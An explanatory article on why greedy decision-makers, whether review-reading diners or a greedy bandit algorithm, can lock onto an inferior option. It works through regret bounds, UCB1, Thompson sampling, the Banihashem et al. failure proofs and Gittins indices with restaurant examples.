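# Greedy choice and collective learning failure: why people or systems that always pick the option that looks best can miss the best one

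## What are greedy choice and collective learning failure?

Greedy choice means picking the option with the highest current estimate, without considering what could be learned from the choice. When many decision-makers do this one after another and learn only from each other's results, the whole group can settle on an inferior option and stay there, which is called a collective learning failure. Economists, statisticians and computer scientists study it with a small model that can be described using a town with two restaurants.

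Each evening one visitor arrives, reads every earlier review, eats at one of the two restaurants, posts an honest review (good or bad) and never returns. Each visitor cares only about that night's meal, so each sensibly chooses the restaurant with the higher share of good reviews. But a review of one restaurant gives no information about the other. If the better restaurant gets a few bad reviews early on, no later visitor has a selfish reason to check whether they were bad luck.

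### The bandit model

The visitors' situation is an example of the multi-armed bandit problem. The name comes from the slot machine, or one-armed bandit, and the problem is like playing a machine with several levers, each with its own odds. Someone has to choose repeatedly from a set of options, called arms. Each option has a mean reward, the true average of its outcomes. If a restaurant pleases seven diners in ten, its mean reward is 0.7. The mean rewards never change, and nobody knows them. Each choice produces one random outcome from the chosen option, and everyone who chooses later can see it.

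*Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) applies this model to review platforms. In the basic version, T agents arrive in order, and each sees the complete history and chooses once between two options, with an outcome of 0 or 1. N0 outcomes of each option are already on record before the first agent arrives, representing reviews from sources such as journalists, influencers and paid reviewers. The agents have no private information and can infer nothing about one option from the other. Real platforms tend to show an average score and a count instead of the full record, but this makes no difference to a greedy agent, who uses only the average.

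Greedy choice fails in this model mostly because an outcome appears only for the option somebody chose. In *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, Slivkins (2019) gives the example of a news site that finds out whether a reader clicked on the headline it displayed, but learns nothing about the headlines it left out. By contrast, an investor who buys one stock each morning can look up every other stock's price that evening, so always buying the stock that looks best does not stop him from learning about the rest. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, point out that the greedy rule fails because of the missing outcomes, not because the choices come in sequence. If people could see every outcome, their estimates of all the options would improve whichever one they chose.

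The usual estimate is the sample average, which is the number of good reviews divided by the number of all reviews. An agent is also greedy if it starts from a prior (probabilities for the mean rewards before seeing any data), updates it to a posterior after seeing the data, and picks the option with the highest posterior average. Economists call this behaviour myopic, and bandit researchers call it pure exploitation. The alternative is exploration, which means choosing an option that currently looks worse in order to learn about it. A visitor who explores should expect a worse dinner, and the better-informed choice goes to later visitors, so someone who leaves town tomorrow has little reason to explore.

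### Regret and failure

The gap, written Δ, is the difference in mean reward between the best option and an inferior one. Regret is the total expected reward that a sequence of T choices loses compared with choosing the best option every time:

Regret(T) = μ\* · T − E[μ(a₁) + … + μ(a_T)]

Here μ\* is the highest mean reward, and μ(a₁) is the mean reward of the first option chosen. With two options, regret is Δ times the expected number of choices of the inferior one. Regret does not include luck in individual outcomes, so a visitor who has a wonderful evening at the worse restaurant still adds Δ to the total.

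Foster and Rakhlin give about the smallest possible example of the greedy rule going wrong. Option 1 always pays exactly 1/2. Option 2 pays 1 with probability 3/4 and otherwise 0, so it is better by Δ = 1/4. Try each option once, then choose greedily. With probability 1/4 the single trial of option 2 produces a 0. Its sample average is then 0, the average of option 1 is 1/2 and will always be 1/2, and nobody touches option 2 again. Every later choice loses 1/4 in expectation. Over T choices the expected regret is therefore at least 1/4 × 1/4 × T, or T/16. (It is "at least" because option 2 can also fall behind later, after a lucky start.)

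This kind of regret is linear, meaning that it grows in proportion to T, so the average loss per choice does not shrink to zero as T grows. The expected loss of 1/16 per dinner is a little misleading, because no town actually loses that amount. In an unlucky town, visitors get stuck on the wrong restaurant and lose 1/4 at every dinner from then on, while in a lucky town they soon settle on the right one.

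A learning failure is the event that all but a few agents choose an inferior option. Banihashem and colleagues make "a few" precise with a number n. In the strongest case n is zero, so no agent ever tries the better option. If this happens with probability p, regret is at least Δ · p · T, so regret grows linearly if p stays above some fixed positive level as T grows. Incomplete learning is a weaker event, in which the best option is tried only finitely many times over an unlimited horizon. That number could be three or three million, so a proof of incomplete learning alone doesn't show how soon the group stopped choosing the best option.

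### A crowd and an algorithm are the same process

A single computer program can replace the people described so far, who each choose once. The program serves T users in turn and always picks the item with the highest average so far. At each step it applies the same rule to the same history, and the outcome comes from the same random source. Every possible sequence of events therefore has the same probability in both cases, so a theorem about one also holds for the other. Banihashem and colleagues call agents "unbiased" if they take the sample average at face value, and note that such agents correspond exactly to the greedy algorithm. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) study the algorithm itself in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, and observe that it also models a platform on which self-interested users see all earlier purchases and reviews.

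The two readings differ in who bears the burden of exploration and who can require it. A designer who cares about the total reward can program some exploration into the system. Among diners, one person bears the burden while others benefit, and no platform can force a customer to try the unpopular place. Even designers have reasons to stay greedy. Slivkins and colleagues mention that exploration burdens the current user, which may be unfair if the benefits go mainly to later users, and that it requires extra engineering.

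In the bandit model, everyone can see everything that others have learned. The process therefore also differs from herding, the better-known explanation of why crowds make mistakes, in which people see earlier choices but not the private information behind them.

### What good algorithms achieve

Even someone willing to explore will have some regret, because they can only learn that an option is inferior by choosing it. In 1985 Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved a lower bound on this regret. In Slivkins's account of the result for 0-or-1 rewards, any algorithm that does tolerably well on every problem must eventually have regret of at least a constant times log T on each particular problem, and the constant grows like 1/Δ as the gap Δ shrinks. The requirement to do tolerably well on every problem excludes rules such as "always choose option 1", which has no regret when option 1 is the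 best.

The benchmark for a good algorithm is thus regret of order (log T)/Δ. Telling apart two options whose means differ by Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ² trials, and each trial of the worse option adds Δ to the regret, so the total is on the order of 1/Δ. The log T factor arises because the algorithm must be more certain which option is better when more choices depend on the answer.

Lai and Robbins also constructed the first algorithms to reach the benchmark, but these had to process the entire sequence of past rewards. As *Online Stochastic Linear Optimization under One-bit Feedback* (2015) recounts, Agrawal found simpler rules based on sample averages in 1995, and Auer and co-authors showed in 2002 that one such rule, UCB1, keeps regret logarithmic at every T, not only in the limit. In expectation, UCB1 chooses an inferior option at most (8/Δ²) ln T + 1 + π²/3 times, a bound that *A Finite-Time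 Analysis of Multi-armed Bandits Problems with Kullback-Leibler Divergences* (2011) restates. Multiplying this bound by Δ gives a bound on regret. The table does this for Foster and Rakhlin's two options, where Δ is 1/4, and compares the result with the greedy rule's T/16.

| Choices (T) | Greedy regret, at least | Greedy loss per choice, at least | UCB1 regret, at most | UCB1 loss per choice, at most |
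|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 62.5 | 0.0625 | 222 | 0.22 |
| 10,000 | 625 | 0.0625 | 296 | 0.030 |
| 100,000 | 6,250 | 0.0625 | 370 | 0.0037 |
| 1,000,000 | 62,500 | 0.0625 | 443 | 0.00044 |

Making ten times as many choices adds only about 74 to the UCB1 bound, so UCB1's loss per choice approaches zero. In the bandit literature, this is the definition of success, and linear regret is the definition of failure. Linear regret takes a while to show, and the bounds in the first row, a lower bound of 62.5 and an upper bound of 222, are compatible with either rule being ahead.

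As the gap Δ shrinks toward zero, (log T)/Δ grows without bound, but the actual loss cannot, because picking the worse of two nearly equal restaurants is almost as good as picking the better one. Banihashem and colleagues therefore state the achievable rate as log T times the smaller of 1/Δ and √T.

Two families of algorithms reach this rate in different ways. Upper-confidence-bound algorithms add a bonus to each option's sample average and choose the option with the highest sum. In UCB1, the standard example, the bonus at step t is √(2 ln t / n) for an option with n trials. A neglected option's bonus grows slowly until the option is tried again. After many trials, the bonus is close to zero and the choice depends mostly on the sample average.

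Thompson sampling draws one random value from the posterior for each option's mean reward and chooses the option with the highest draw. The chance of choosing an option therefore equals the probability, given the data, that it is the best. An option with few trials has a wide posterior, so it sometimes produces the highest draw, while an option with a long, poor record almost never does.

*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) compares greedy choice with Thompson sampling on three options. The first two have had 1,000 trials each, with 600 and 400 successes, and the third has had five trials with two successes. Greedy choice takes the first option and will very likely keep taking it forever, because one more success or failure barely changes an average over 1,000 trials. Ignoring the second option is sensible, but the third option's success rate is still uncertain,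 and Thompson sampling picks it with probability 0.18.

UCB1 would pick the third option at once because its bonus after five trials is about 1.7. If the average stayed at 0.4, UCB1 would keep picking it for about 140 more trials before returning to the first, losing roughly 28 successes. That is a considerable loss for learning that the third option is worse. But if the third option's true success rate is 0.8, greedy choice indefinitely misses 28 successes in every 140 choices.

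### Where the ideas came from

Thompson proposed his method in 1933 for clinical trials of two treatments, where some patients receive the worse treatment while researchers learn which is better. Russo and colleagues report that researchers largely ignored the method for most of the next eight decades, though several reinvented it. The modern problem dates from Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*. He wrote that, until shortly before then, statistical theory had dealt only with experiments whose sample size and composition were fixed from the start, partly because people tended to consult statisticians after the experiment was over. He wanted designs that respond to observations as they come in. A National Academy of Sciences memoir (2024) counts this among the research areas Robbins created between 1951 and 1956, although Thompson's work came earlier.

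Most later research was about how to explore well. The claim that exploration is needed at all was folklore, based on examples like Foster and Rakhlin's, in which each option is tried once. The folklore argument becomes very weak with more initial samples, because it depends on all N0 of the better restaurant's initial reviews being bad. With 20 reviews and a mean reward of 0.5, the chance of that is about one in a million, and a failure that rare would hardly matter. Researchers had proofs for particular pricing and control problems, but those showed only that the failure probability was above zero.

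Banihashem and colleagues published a general, quantitative proof in 2023, though early versions of their results on the greedy algorithm appeared in a chapter of Slivkins's textbook. They know of no earlier general result, published or folklore, which they find surprising given the size of the bandit literature. They also prove a much higher minimum chance of failure than the folklore argument did. For two options close enough in quality, this guaranteed minimum falls only in proportion to 1/√N0, so a hundred times as many initial reviews cut it by a factor of ten.

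## How does an unlucky early run shut out the best option for good?

Greedy choice corrects overestimates but leaves underestimates in place, because only the option that looks best gets new data. Suppose a few lucky reviews make the worse restaurant look better than it is. Visitors go there because of those reviews, have ordinary dinners and post ordinary reviews, and the average soon drifts back to the truth. If a few unlucky reviews instead make the better restaurant look worse than it is, visitors stay away, nobody posts anything new, and the average stays too low.

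This asymmetry biases the average review downward. Suppose a restaurant pleases six diners in ten, and a good review counts as 1 and a bad one as 0. One visitor goes, and a second goes only if the first posts a good review. With probability 0.4 the first review is bad and the average stays at 0. With probability 0.6 it is good, the second visitor goes, and the expected average of the two reviews is 0.8. The overall expected average is therefore 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, although the true mean is 0.6. Both visitors review honestly, so the error comes entirely from the rule that visits stop after a bad first review.

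Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give a formula for the size of this error:

bias of an option's average = −Cov(average, number of trials) / E[number of trials]

The covariance measures how strongly the two quantities rise and fall together. In the restaurant example it is 0.192 and the expected number of trials is 1.6, so the bias is −0.12, the difference between 0.48 and 0.6. Whenever better outcomes from an option lead people to try it more often, the covariance is positive and the option's average tends to be too low. Shin and colleagues show that this also holds for UCB1-style rules and common forms of Thompson sampling. Unlike greedy choice, those rules keep returning to every option, so the error fades in the long run.

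The result applies to an option that the analyst names in advance. Picking the current leader from the data adds a bias in the opposite direction, because the leader of several similar options is often the one with the luckiest reviews.

### Six in ten against five in ten

If the restaurant that pleases six diners in ten competes with one that pleases five in ten, and each has one review before the first visitor arrives, there are four possible combinations of good and bad reviews.

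| Better restaurant's first review | Worse restaurant's first review | Probability | What greedy visitors do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Good | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 | Always choose the worse one |
| Bad | Bad | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 | Toss a coin until one restaurant gets a good review |
| Good | Bad | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | Always choose the better one |
| Good | Good | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | Could settle on either |

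*Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) describes the case in the top row as the classic example against the greedy rule. The better restaurant has an average of 0. The worse one has one good review, so its average stays above 0 however many bad reviews follow. Every later visitor therefore chooses the worse restaurant over the better one.

When both first reviews are bad, the averages are tied at 0, and each visitor tosses a fair coin until one restaurant gets a good review. Each evening, the better restaurant gets one with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, and the worse one with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The worse restaurant therefore gets a good review first with probability 0.25/0.55, or 5/11, and then the better one is stuck at 0 as before. This adds 0.2 × 5/11, or about 0.09, to the probability of failure, bringing it to 0.29 before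 the bottom row is counted.

The bottom row is harder to work out. We can imagine that each restaurant has a list of outcomes written in advance, and each new diner uncovers the next entry. Banihashem and colleagues use such a list in their proofs and call it a reward tape. The tape doesn't change any probabilities, but it defines how a restaurant's average would have changed if people had kept going there.

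Each restaurant's running average has a lowest point somewhere along its list, and greedy visitors end up at the restaurant whose lowest point is higher. Suppose the worse restaurant's average would never fall below 0.45, while the better one's would at some point fall to 0.40. Visitors may switch between the two for a while, but if they keep returning to the better restaurant, its average will eventually reach 0.40. The other restaurant's average will still be at least 0.45, so nobody will go back to the better one, even though more visits would eventually have raised its average to 0.6.

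A better option usually has a higher lowest point, but a poor run near the start can push its lowest point below the worse option's. Cases where this happens after both first reviews are good add about 0.07 to the probability that such a town settles on the wrong restaurant, bringing the total to roughly 0.36.

### Do more early reviews prevent it?

One review each is an extreme case, and the obvious remedy is to start with more. In the folklore argument, failure happens when every early review of the better restaurant is bad. With ten reviews each, the chance of that falls to (1 − 0.6)¹⁰, or about 0.0001.

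Much less bad luck can shut out the better restaurant, though, because it only has to fall behind a rival that then stays ahead. Four good reviews out of ten would put it behind a rival with five, and a restaurant with a 60% chance of a good review each time gets four or fewer about one time in six.

Banihashem and colleagues turn this observation into a general bound. With N0 initial samples of each of two options and a gap of Δ, the probability that no greedy agent ever tries the better option is at least of the order

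(1/√N0) · exp(−O(N0Δ²))

"Of the order" and the O leave out constants, which depend on how close the means are to 0 or 1. The bound assumes that both means lie between c and 1 − c for some fixed c, and that N0 is at least 1/c. For the two restaurants, three reviews each are enough to meet this minimum for N0.

The quantity 1/√N0 is also roughly the size of the error in an average of N0 outcomes. For means near one half, the typical error is 0.5/√N0, which is 0.16 for ten reviews and 0.016 for a thousand. If the gap is below the order of 1/√N0, the initial data aren't enough to tell the options apart reliably. The exponential factor is then no smaller than some constant, so the bound is of order 1/√N0. If the gap is larger, the exponential factor makes the bound fall quickly.

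More initial data helps, but it takes on the order of 1/Δ² samples of each option before failure starts to become rare, where Δ is the gap between the options' average rewards. For failure to be very rare over T agents, the gap has to be larger than about √(log T / N0), where N0 is the number of initial samples of each option. With a gap that large, the initial samples alone are enough to identify the best option with high probability.

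*Bandit Social Learning under Myopic Behavior*, the conference paper by Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, states this result with Δ where the later version has 1/√N0. The later version's introduction still describes the failure probability as scaling with the gap, Δ. Read literally, this wrongly implies that failure becomes rarer as the two options become more alike, when similar options are easier to confuse. The loss from a failure does shrink with the gap. In the small-gap case, the later version gives regret of at least the order of (Δ/√N0) · T.

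### How the proof works

Call the mean of the better option μ₁ and that of the worse option μ₂. The proof sets two thresholds, q₁ and q₂, both a little below μ₂, with q₁ the lower of the two. It then looks for a run in which both of these things happen:

- the average of the better option's N0 initial samples is at most q₁ (a poor start);
- the running average of the worse option never falls below q₂, however often people choose it (a steady rival).

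Together they guarantee failure. The first agent sees an average of at most q₁ for the better option and at least q₂ for the worse one, so it picks the worse one. This reveals the next entry on the worse option's list. The worse option's average is still at least q₂, and the better option's average has not changed. The second agent therefore faces the same comparison and makes the same choice, as does every agent after that.

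Whether the better option starts poorly depends only on its own list, and whether the worse option stays steady depends only on the worse option's list. The lists are independent, so the probability that both happen is the product of the two probabilities. The remaining step is to show that neither probability is too small.

To bound the probability of a poor start, the proof needs an anti-concentration inequality, which gives a lower bound on the chance that an average strays far from its mean. The more familiar concentration inequalities give an upper bound. If outcomes have mean p, the average of n of them falls to q or lower with probability at least of the order exp(−O(n(p − q)²)). The probability of a shortfall of about one standard error therefore does not shrink as n grows. The usual derivation, from Stirling's approximation for factorials, would weaken this bound by a factor of √n,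 making the final bound of order 1/N0 instead of 1/√N0.

The steady rival's average could fall below q₂ at any time, but nearly all of the risk comes early, because a new outcome barely moves an average over many earlier ones. Banihashem and colleagues show that if outcomes have mean p, the running average stays at or above a lower level q forever with probability at least of the order p − q.

Their argument works like a bet against the option. A gambler starts with a fortune of 1, which grows when the option fails and shrinks when it succeeds, in proportions that make the game exactly fair. By Ville's inequality, a gambler in a fair game whose fortune is never negative has at most a 1/x chance of ever multiplying it by x. Now suppose the option's first outcome is a success, which has probability p. This puts the total number of successes 1 − q above the level needed for an average of q.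 For the average to fall below q later, the option would have to use up that cushion, and the gambler would have to become richer by a corresponding factor. The resulting bound is

P(the average never falls below q) ≥ p · (1 − u^(1−q))

where u is the number between 0 and 1 that makes the game fair, meaning that p · u^(1−q) + (1 − p) · u^(−q) = 1.

For the restaurant with mean 0.5 and a threshold of 1/3, the bound is 0.31, and the exact probability is 0.38. The better restaurant gets three or fewer good reviews out of ten with probability 0.055, which leaves its average at 0.3 or lower, below the threshold. Multiplying 0.055 by 0.31 gives 0.017, about 160 times the 0.0001 from the argument that needs ten bad reviews in a row. These thresholds are only one convenient choice.

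To get the general bound, set q₂ below μ₂ by a small constant times 1/√N0, and set q₁ twice as far below μ₂. The rival is then steady with probability at least of order 1/√N0. A poor start requires the better option's average to fall short of its true mean by Δ plus a fraction of a typical error, which has probability at least of order exp(−O(N0Δ²)). Multiplying the two probabilities gives the bound in the previous section.

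### The actual chance of failure is higher

The proof requires the worse option's running average to stay above q₂ from the first outcome, which is stricter than necessary because the first agent arrives only after N0 outcomes. Dropping the requirement before that point makes a considerable difference. With ten reviews of each restaurant and means of 0.6 and 0.5, the probability that no visitor ever tries the better one is about 0.10.

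For larger samples, when both means are close to one half, a normal approximation gives a probability of about Q(x)² that nobody tries the better option, where x = Δ√(2·N0) and Q(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds x. The table shows this probability for two gaps.

| Initial samples of each option | Better option never tried, gap 0.1 | Better option never tried, gap 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
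| 10 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | below 0.000001 | 0.034 |
| 10,000 | practically zero | 0.000005 |

Groups may also try the better option for a while and then drop it for good. Including those cases roughly doubles each figure.

As the gap shrinks to zero, the probability in the table approaches 1/4 regardless of the number of initial samples. So for close options the bound of order 1/√N0 holds but is loose, and extra data barely lowers the probability until there is enough to detect the gap. A hundred reviews of each option are nearly enough when the gap is 0.1, but when it is 0.02 they still leave about a 15% chance that nobody ever tries the better option, though each visitor then loses only 0.02 in expectation.

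### Why more agents do not help

The number of agents, T, does not appear in the bound on the failure probability. In a failed run, all of the new data is about the worse option, so a million more reviews would only make the estimate that it pleases half its diners more precise.

Escape also becomes less likely as reviews of the worse option accumulate. Suppose the better restaurant is stuck at three good reviews out of ten, and the worse one has five out of ten. Visitors will reconsider the better restaurant only if the worse one's average falls to 0.3. The chance that it ever falls even below 1/3 is about 6%. If the worse restaurant instead reaches 50 good reviews out of 100, the chance of it ever falling below 1/3 is about 2 in 100 billion. Groups that escape nearly always do so early, while the leading option's average is based on few outcomes and can still move.

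Adding agents therefore leaves the failure probability almost unchanged, while the guaranteed loss grows in proportion to their number.

In this argument, Banihashem and colleagues follow a particular way of choosing on one fixed problem and show that, with some probability, it stops producing the data that would reveal its mistake. The logarithmic lower bound of Lai and Robbins is proved very differently, by comparing two similar problems and showing that no algorithm can tell them apart without sometimes trying an inferior option. Banihashem and colleagues also prove their result for a wider class of agents, including mildly optimistic and pessimistic ones, though the thresholds then have to be further apart.

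### More than two options

How extra options affect the chance of failure depends on whether they are good or bad. Suppose ten restaurants have one review each, and the best has a mean of 0.6 while the other nine have 0.5. If the best restaurant gets a bad first review, which happens with probability 0.4, at least one of its nine rivals will almost certainly have a good one, and the best restaurant is shut out. The probability of failing in this way alone is 0.399, compared with 0.2 when there is a single rival.

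If the numbers are reversed, with nine restaurants at 0.6 and one at 0.5, the same kind of opening leaves the group at the poor restaurant only if all nine good ones get a bad first review and the poor one gets a good review. The probability of that is about 0.00013.

Banihashem and colleagues prove a general version. Rank the options from best to worst, and choose two ranks m and k, with m above k in the ranking (so m is the smaller number). For greedy agents, the probability that nobody ever chooses any of the top m options is at least

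min{ 1/2, (k − m) · Ω(1/√N0) · exp(−O(m · N0 · Δₖ²)) }

Here Δₖ is the gap between the best option and the one ranked k, and Ω(1/√N0) means at least a constant times 1/√N0. As before, the proof combines a poor start with a steady rival. All of the top m options must start poorly, which puts m in the exponent and makes failure much less likely. But only one of the k − m options ranked below them has to be a steady rival, and each gives a separate chance of that, which explains the factor k − m.

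When several good options are nearly tied, a serious loss requires all of them to be shut out, which is why being able to set m above 1 matters. The corresponding bound on regret is the failure probability times T times the gap between the best option and the one ranked m + 1, which is the best option left once the top m are shut out.

Whether a longer list of options makes failure more likely also depends on whether the initial data grows with the list. If a town has 100 reviews in total, ten restaurants can have ten each, but a hundred restaurants can have only one each, so a single bad evening may be enough to exclude any of them. The theorem holds both for a fixed number of reviews per option and for a fixed total, and Banihashem and colleagues don't say which is more natural.

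### Simulations

The bounds contain unspecified constants, so Banihashem and colleagues also simulated the process with two options. They used means of 0.55 and 0.45 for a large gap, and 0.51 and 0.49 for a small one. They ran each setting 1,000 times, with 1,000 agents per run. All agents in a run behaved the same way, and the settings ranged from pessimistic through greedy to optimistic.

For each time t, the curve shows the share of runs in which every agent from t to the end chose the worse option. The beginning of the curve is the informative part because it shows how often the group was already stuck early on. The curve can only rise towards the end, since a run counts there even if only its last few agents chose the worse option, which might be a temporary lapse. With 1,000 runs, the standard error of each share is at most about 1.6 percentage points.

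They found significant failures at both gaps, and these worsened as the agents became less optimistic. More strongly optimistic agents also failed, but less often, and the simulations needed 10,000 agents to show this clearly. Under the strict definition, a run doesn't count as a failure if it includes even one late visit to the better option. Failure rates rose only slightly when the researchers allowed a few such visits, which suggests that the strict definition explains little of why the smaller shares were so low.

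## Does the failure come from poor reasoning by the individuals?

No, a group can miss the better option even if every member reasons perfectly, because the person who makes a trial bears any loss from it, while other people get most of the benefit.

Suppose a town has an old restaurant that everyone knows pleases half its diners, so a dinner there is worth 0.5. A new restaurant has just opened. With probability 0.4 it pleases everyone and a dinner there is worth 1, and otherwise it pleases nobody and a dinner is worth 0. Every visitor knows these probabilities. A dinner at the new restaurant is worth 0.4 in expectation, so the first visitor goes to the old one. Every later visitor has the same information and does the same. The lack of customers isn't evidence against the new restaurant, since visitors would stay away whether it was good or bad.

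One dinner at the new restaurant would settle the question. Whoever goes gives up 0.1 in expectation. If the review is good, every later visitor gets 1 instead of 0.5. If it is bad, later visitors go to the old restaurant, as they would have done anyway. Each later visitor therefore gains 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 on average, and the net gain to a group of T visitors is

0.2 · (T − 1) − 0.1

This is already positive for two visitors, at 0.1, and is 19.7 for a hundred, but none of the hundred has a selfish reason to go.

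Economists would call the missing review a public good, because one person can read it without leaving less for others, and its writer can't keep anyone from reading it. People tend to supply too little of such goods because they bear the whole burden and receive only part of the benefit. But someone who planned to eat in town twice would try the new place, since the expected gain of 0.2 at the second dinner exceeds the loss of 0.1 at the first. Several such people might still each wait for another to go first.

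### Careful statisticians get stuck too

The visitors in the earlier examples used poor statistics when they rated a restaurant at 0 after one bad review. A Bayesian visitor would do better. If the visitor initially considers every mean reward between 0 and 1 equally likely, the posterior average after s good reviews out of n is (s + 1)/(n + 2), which is 1/3 after a single bad review.

Bayesian reasoning helps a little. In the earlier case, the restaurant that pleases six in ten visitors starts with a bad review, and the one that pleases five in ten starts with a good one. Visitors who use sample averages never try the better restaurant. Bayesian visitors start with posterior averages of 1/3 for the better restaurant and 2/3 for the worse one, and they will consider the better one if the worse one's average ever falls to 1/3. But the probability that anyone ever tries the better restaurant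 is only about 0.20.

Banihashem and colleagues extend their failure bounds to Bayesian agents whose separate beliefs about each option follow Beta distributions, a standard family for unknown probabilities. Such an agent's posterior average stays within a confidence interval around the sample average. When the initial beliefs are weak or the initial samples are numerous, this interval is narrow, and the bounds for mildly optimistic and pessimistic agents apply. The result treats the true means as fixed, and they may have nothing to do with the agents' beliefs, so a critic could still blame those beliefs for the failure.

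Their next theorem rules this out by assuming that the beliefs are correct. Chance draws the two means, μ₁ and μ₂, from a prior that every agent knows. Each agent sees the full history, updates perfectly and picks the option with the highest posterior average. There are no initial samples, because the prior already includes anything the agents know. Let Δₚ be the expected value of μ₁ − μ₂ under the prior, and suppose that it is positive, so option 1 looks better at the start. Then

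P(nobody ever tries option 2) ≥ Δₚ

The bound has no hidden constants and doesn't depend on the number of agents. The prior can take any form, and what people learn about one option may change their view of the other.

### The proof

The argument follows a single number, the agents' current estimate of how much better option 1 is.

1. Let Zₜ be the expected value of μ₁ − μ₂ given everything that agent t has seen. An agent chooses option 2 only if Zₜ is zero or negative. Before any data arrives, Z₁ = Δₚ.
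2. New data can move Z up or down, but the expected change is always zero. If the agents expected tomorrow's estimate to be higher than today's, today's estimate would already be too low. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.
3. Let τ be the number of the first agent who chooses option 2, or T + 1 if nobody does. The optional stopping theorem applies to a martingale that stops at a moment that depends only on the past and comes before some fixed deadline. Its average value at that moment equals its starting value, so E[Z_τ] = Δₚ.
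4. In runs where someone tries option 2, Z_τ is at most 0. In all other runs it is at most 1, because both means lie between 0 and 1. The average of Z_τ is therefore at most the probability that nobody tries option 2.
5. That average equals Δₚ, so the probability is at least Δₚ.

The same reasoning applies to a gambler who starts a fair game with 20 cents, stops when the money is gone and can never hold more than a dollar. The gambler must have money left at the end at least 20% of the time, or the average final amount would be less than 20 cents.

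The bound can be very loose. In the example of the old and new restaurants, the bound Δₚ is 0.1, but the probability that nobody tries the new one is 1. Everyone already knows the old restaurant's mean, so dinners there reveal nothing new and Z stays at 0.1. If visitors could become disappointed with the old restaurant, they would sometimes switch. If its mean is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the new restaurant has a prior average of 1/3, the bound is 1/6 and the actual probability is about 0.40.

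In other cases the bound is exact. Suppose there is a 0.2 probability that the first restaurant pleases everyone and the second pleases no one, and that otherwise neither pleases anyone. If visitors choose the second restaurant when the two are tied, they try it as soon as the first disappoints them. The probability that they never try it is therefore exactly 0.2, which equals Δₚ. But they lose nothing by never trying it, because the second restaurant is never better than the first.

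Banihashem and colleagues also state a version for any number of options, in which the probability that nobody ever chooses an option from a set S is at least the expected best mean outside S minus the expected best mean inside S. This can't be right as written. Suppose S contains one restaurant that everyone knows pleases six diners in ten, and two other restaurants each independently please everyone or nobody with equal probability. The better of those two has an expected mean of 0.75, so the probability that nobody ever visits the known restaurant should be at least 0.15. But greedy visitors rate the other two at 0.5 each, so the first visitor chooses the known one. The proof does work if a single option outside S, picked in advance, replaces the best one outside S.

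### When the group loses by it

For linear regret, option 2 also has to be better in some of the cases where nobody tries it. Banihashem and colleagues look for three things that happen together, for some small number α:

- option 1 is not close to perfect (μ₁ is below 1 − 2α);
- option 2 is close to perfect (μ₂ is above 1 − α);
- nobody ever tries option 2.

Every choice then loses at least α. They pick α small enough that option 1 reaches 1 − 2α with probability at most Δₚ/2. By the theorem, the probability that nobody tries option 2 is at least Δₚ, so the probability that nobody tries it and option 1 is below 1 − 2α is at least Δₚ/2.

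The remaining step uses the fact that, until someone tries option 2, the history contains only outcomes of option 1. For any given value of μ₁, the true quality of option 2 therefore has no influence on whether people ever try it. An excellent option 2 is just as likely to stay untried as a terrible one. Let Λ be the probability that μ₂ exceeds 1 − α, taken at the value of μ₁ that makes it smallest. Then

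expected regret ≥ (α/2) · Δₚ · Λ · T

The regret here is averaged over the prior and grows linearly if α and Λ are both positive. This holds, for example, if the prior has a density that stays above some positive level for every possible pair of means. If the two means are independent, it is enough that option 1 is perfect with probability below Δₚ/2 and that option 2 has a positive probability of being within any given distance of perfect. A similar condition applies to priors that give option 1 only finitely many possible means.

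The formula guarantees a loss of at least about 0.005 per visitor for the old and new restaurants. The actual expected loss is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 per visitor, about forty times as much.

### One far-sighted diner

A resident who eats out every evening gets the whole benefit of trying the new restaurant. If all T dinners matter equally to her, she tries it first whenever T is at least 2. Economists more often assume that people discount the future, so a reward t dinners from now counts only γᵗ times as much as one today, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Greedy choice corresponds to γ = 0. With γ = 0.9, all dinners from today onward have a combined weight of 1/(1 − γ) = 10. A discount factor of 0.9 can also represent a 10% chance that each dinner is the last, in which case the resident expects ten dinners in total.

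John Gittins found the best strategy for the discounted bandit problem by comparing each uncertain option with a sure one. The problem looks hopeless at first because every choice affects what the learner will know at all later ones. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) retells a story about a well-known researcher who heard that someone had solved it and replied that the problem was "not of such a nature that it can be solved".

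The Gittins index of an option is the sure payoff λ per round that would make the learner indifferent between two plans. One is to take λ forever. The other is to try the uncertain option at least once, with the right to switch to λ for good at any later time. Farias and Gutin (2022), in *Optimistic Gittins Indices*, write this as

λ/(1 − γ) = max over τ of E[X₁ + γX₂ + … + γ^(τ−1)·X_τ + γ^τ · λ/(1 − γ)]

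where X₁, X₂ and so on are the option's outcomes, and τ is the number of trials before switching, which may depend on the outcomes so far. Gittins proved in 1979 that always choosing the option with the highest index maximises the expected discounted total. The theorem requires independent options that don't change while nobody chooses them. Each index depends only on γ and the option's own record, so the learner can calculate it without considering the other options. As Scully and Terenin point out, this optimal rule is itself greedy, but the number that it maximises already includes the value of learning.

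The new restaurant's index is easy to find because one dinner reveals everything. After that dinner, the resident stays if it was good and takes λ if it was bad, so

λ/(1 − γ) = 0.4 + γ/(1 − γ) · (0.4 + 0.6λ), which gives λ = 0.4/(1 − 0.6γ)

With γ = 0, the index is the expected value, 0.4. It reaches 0.5 at γ = 1/3, so any resident more patient than that tries the new restaurant before settling. At γ = 0.9, the index is 0.87.

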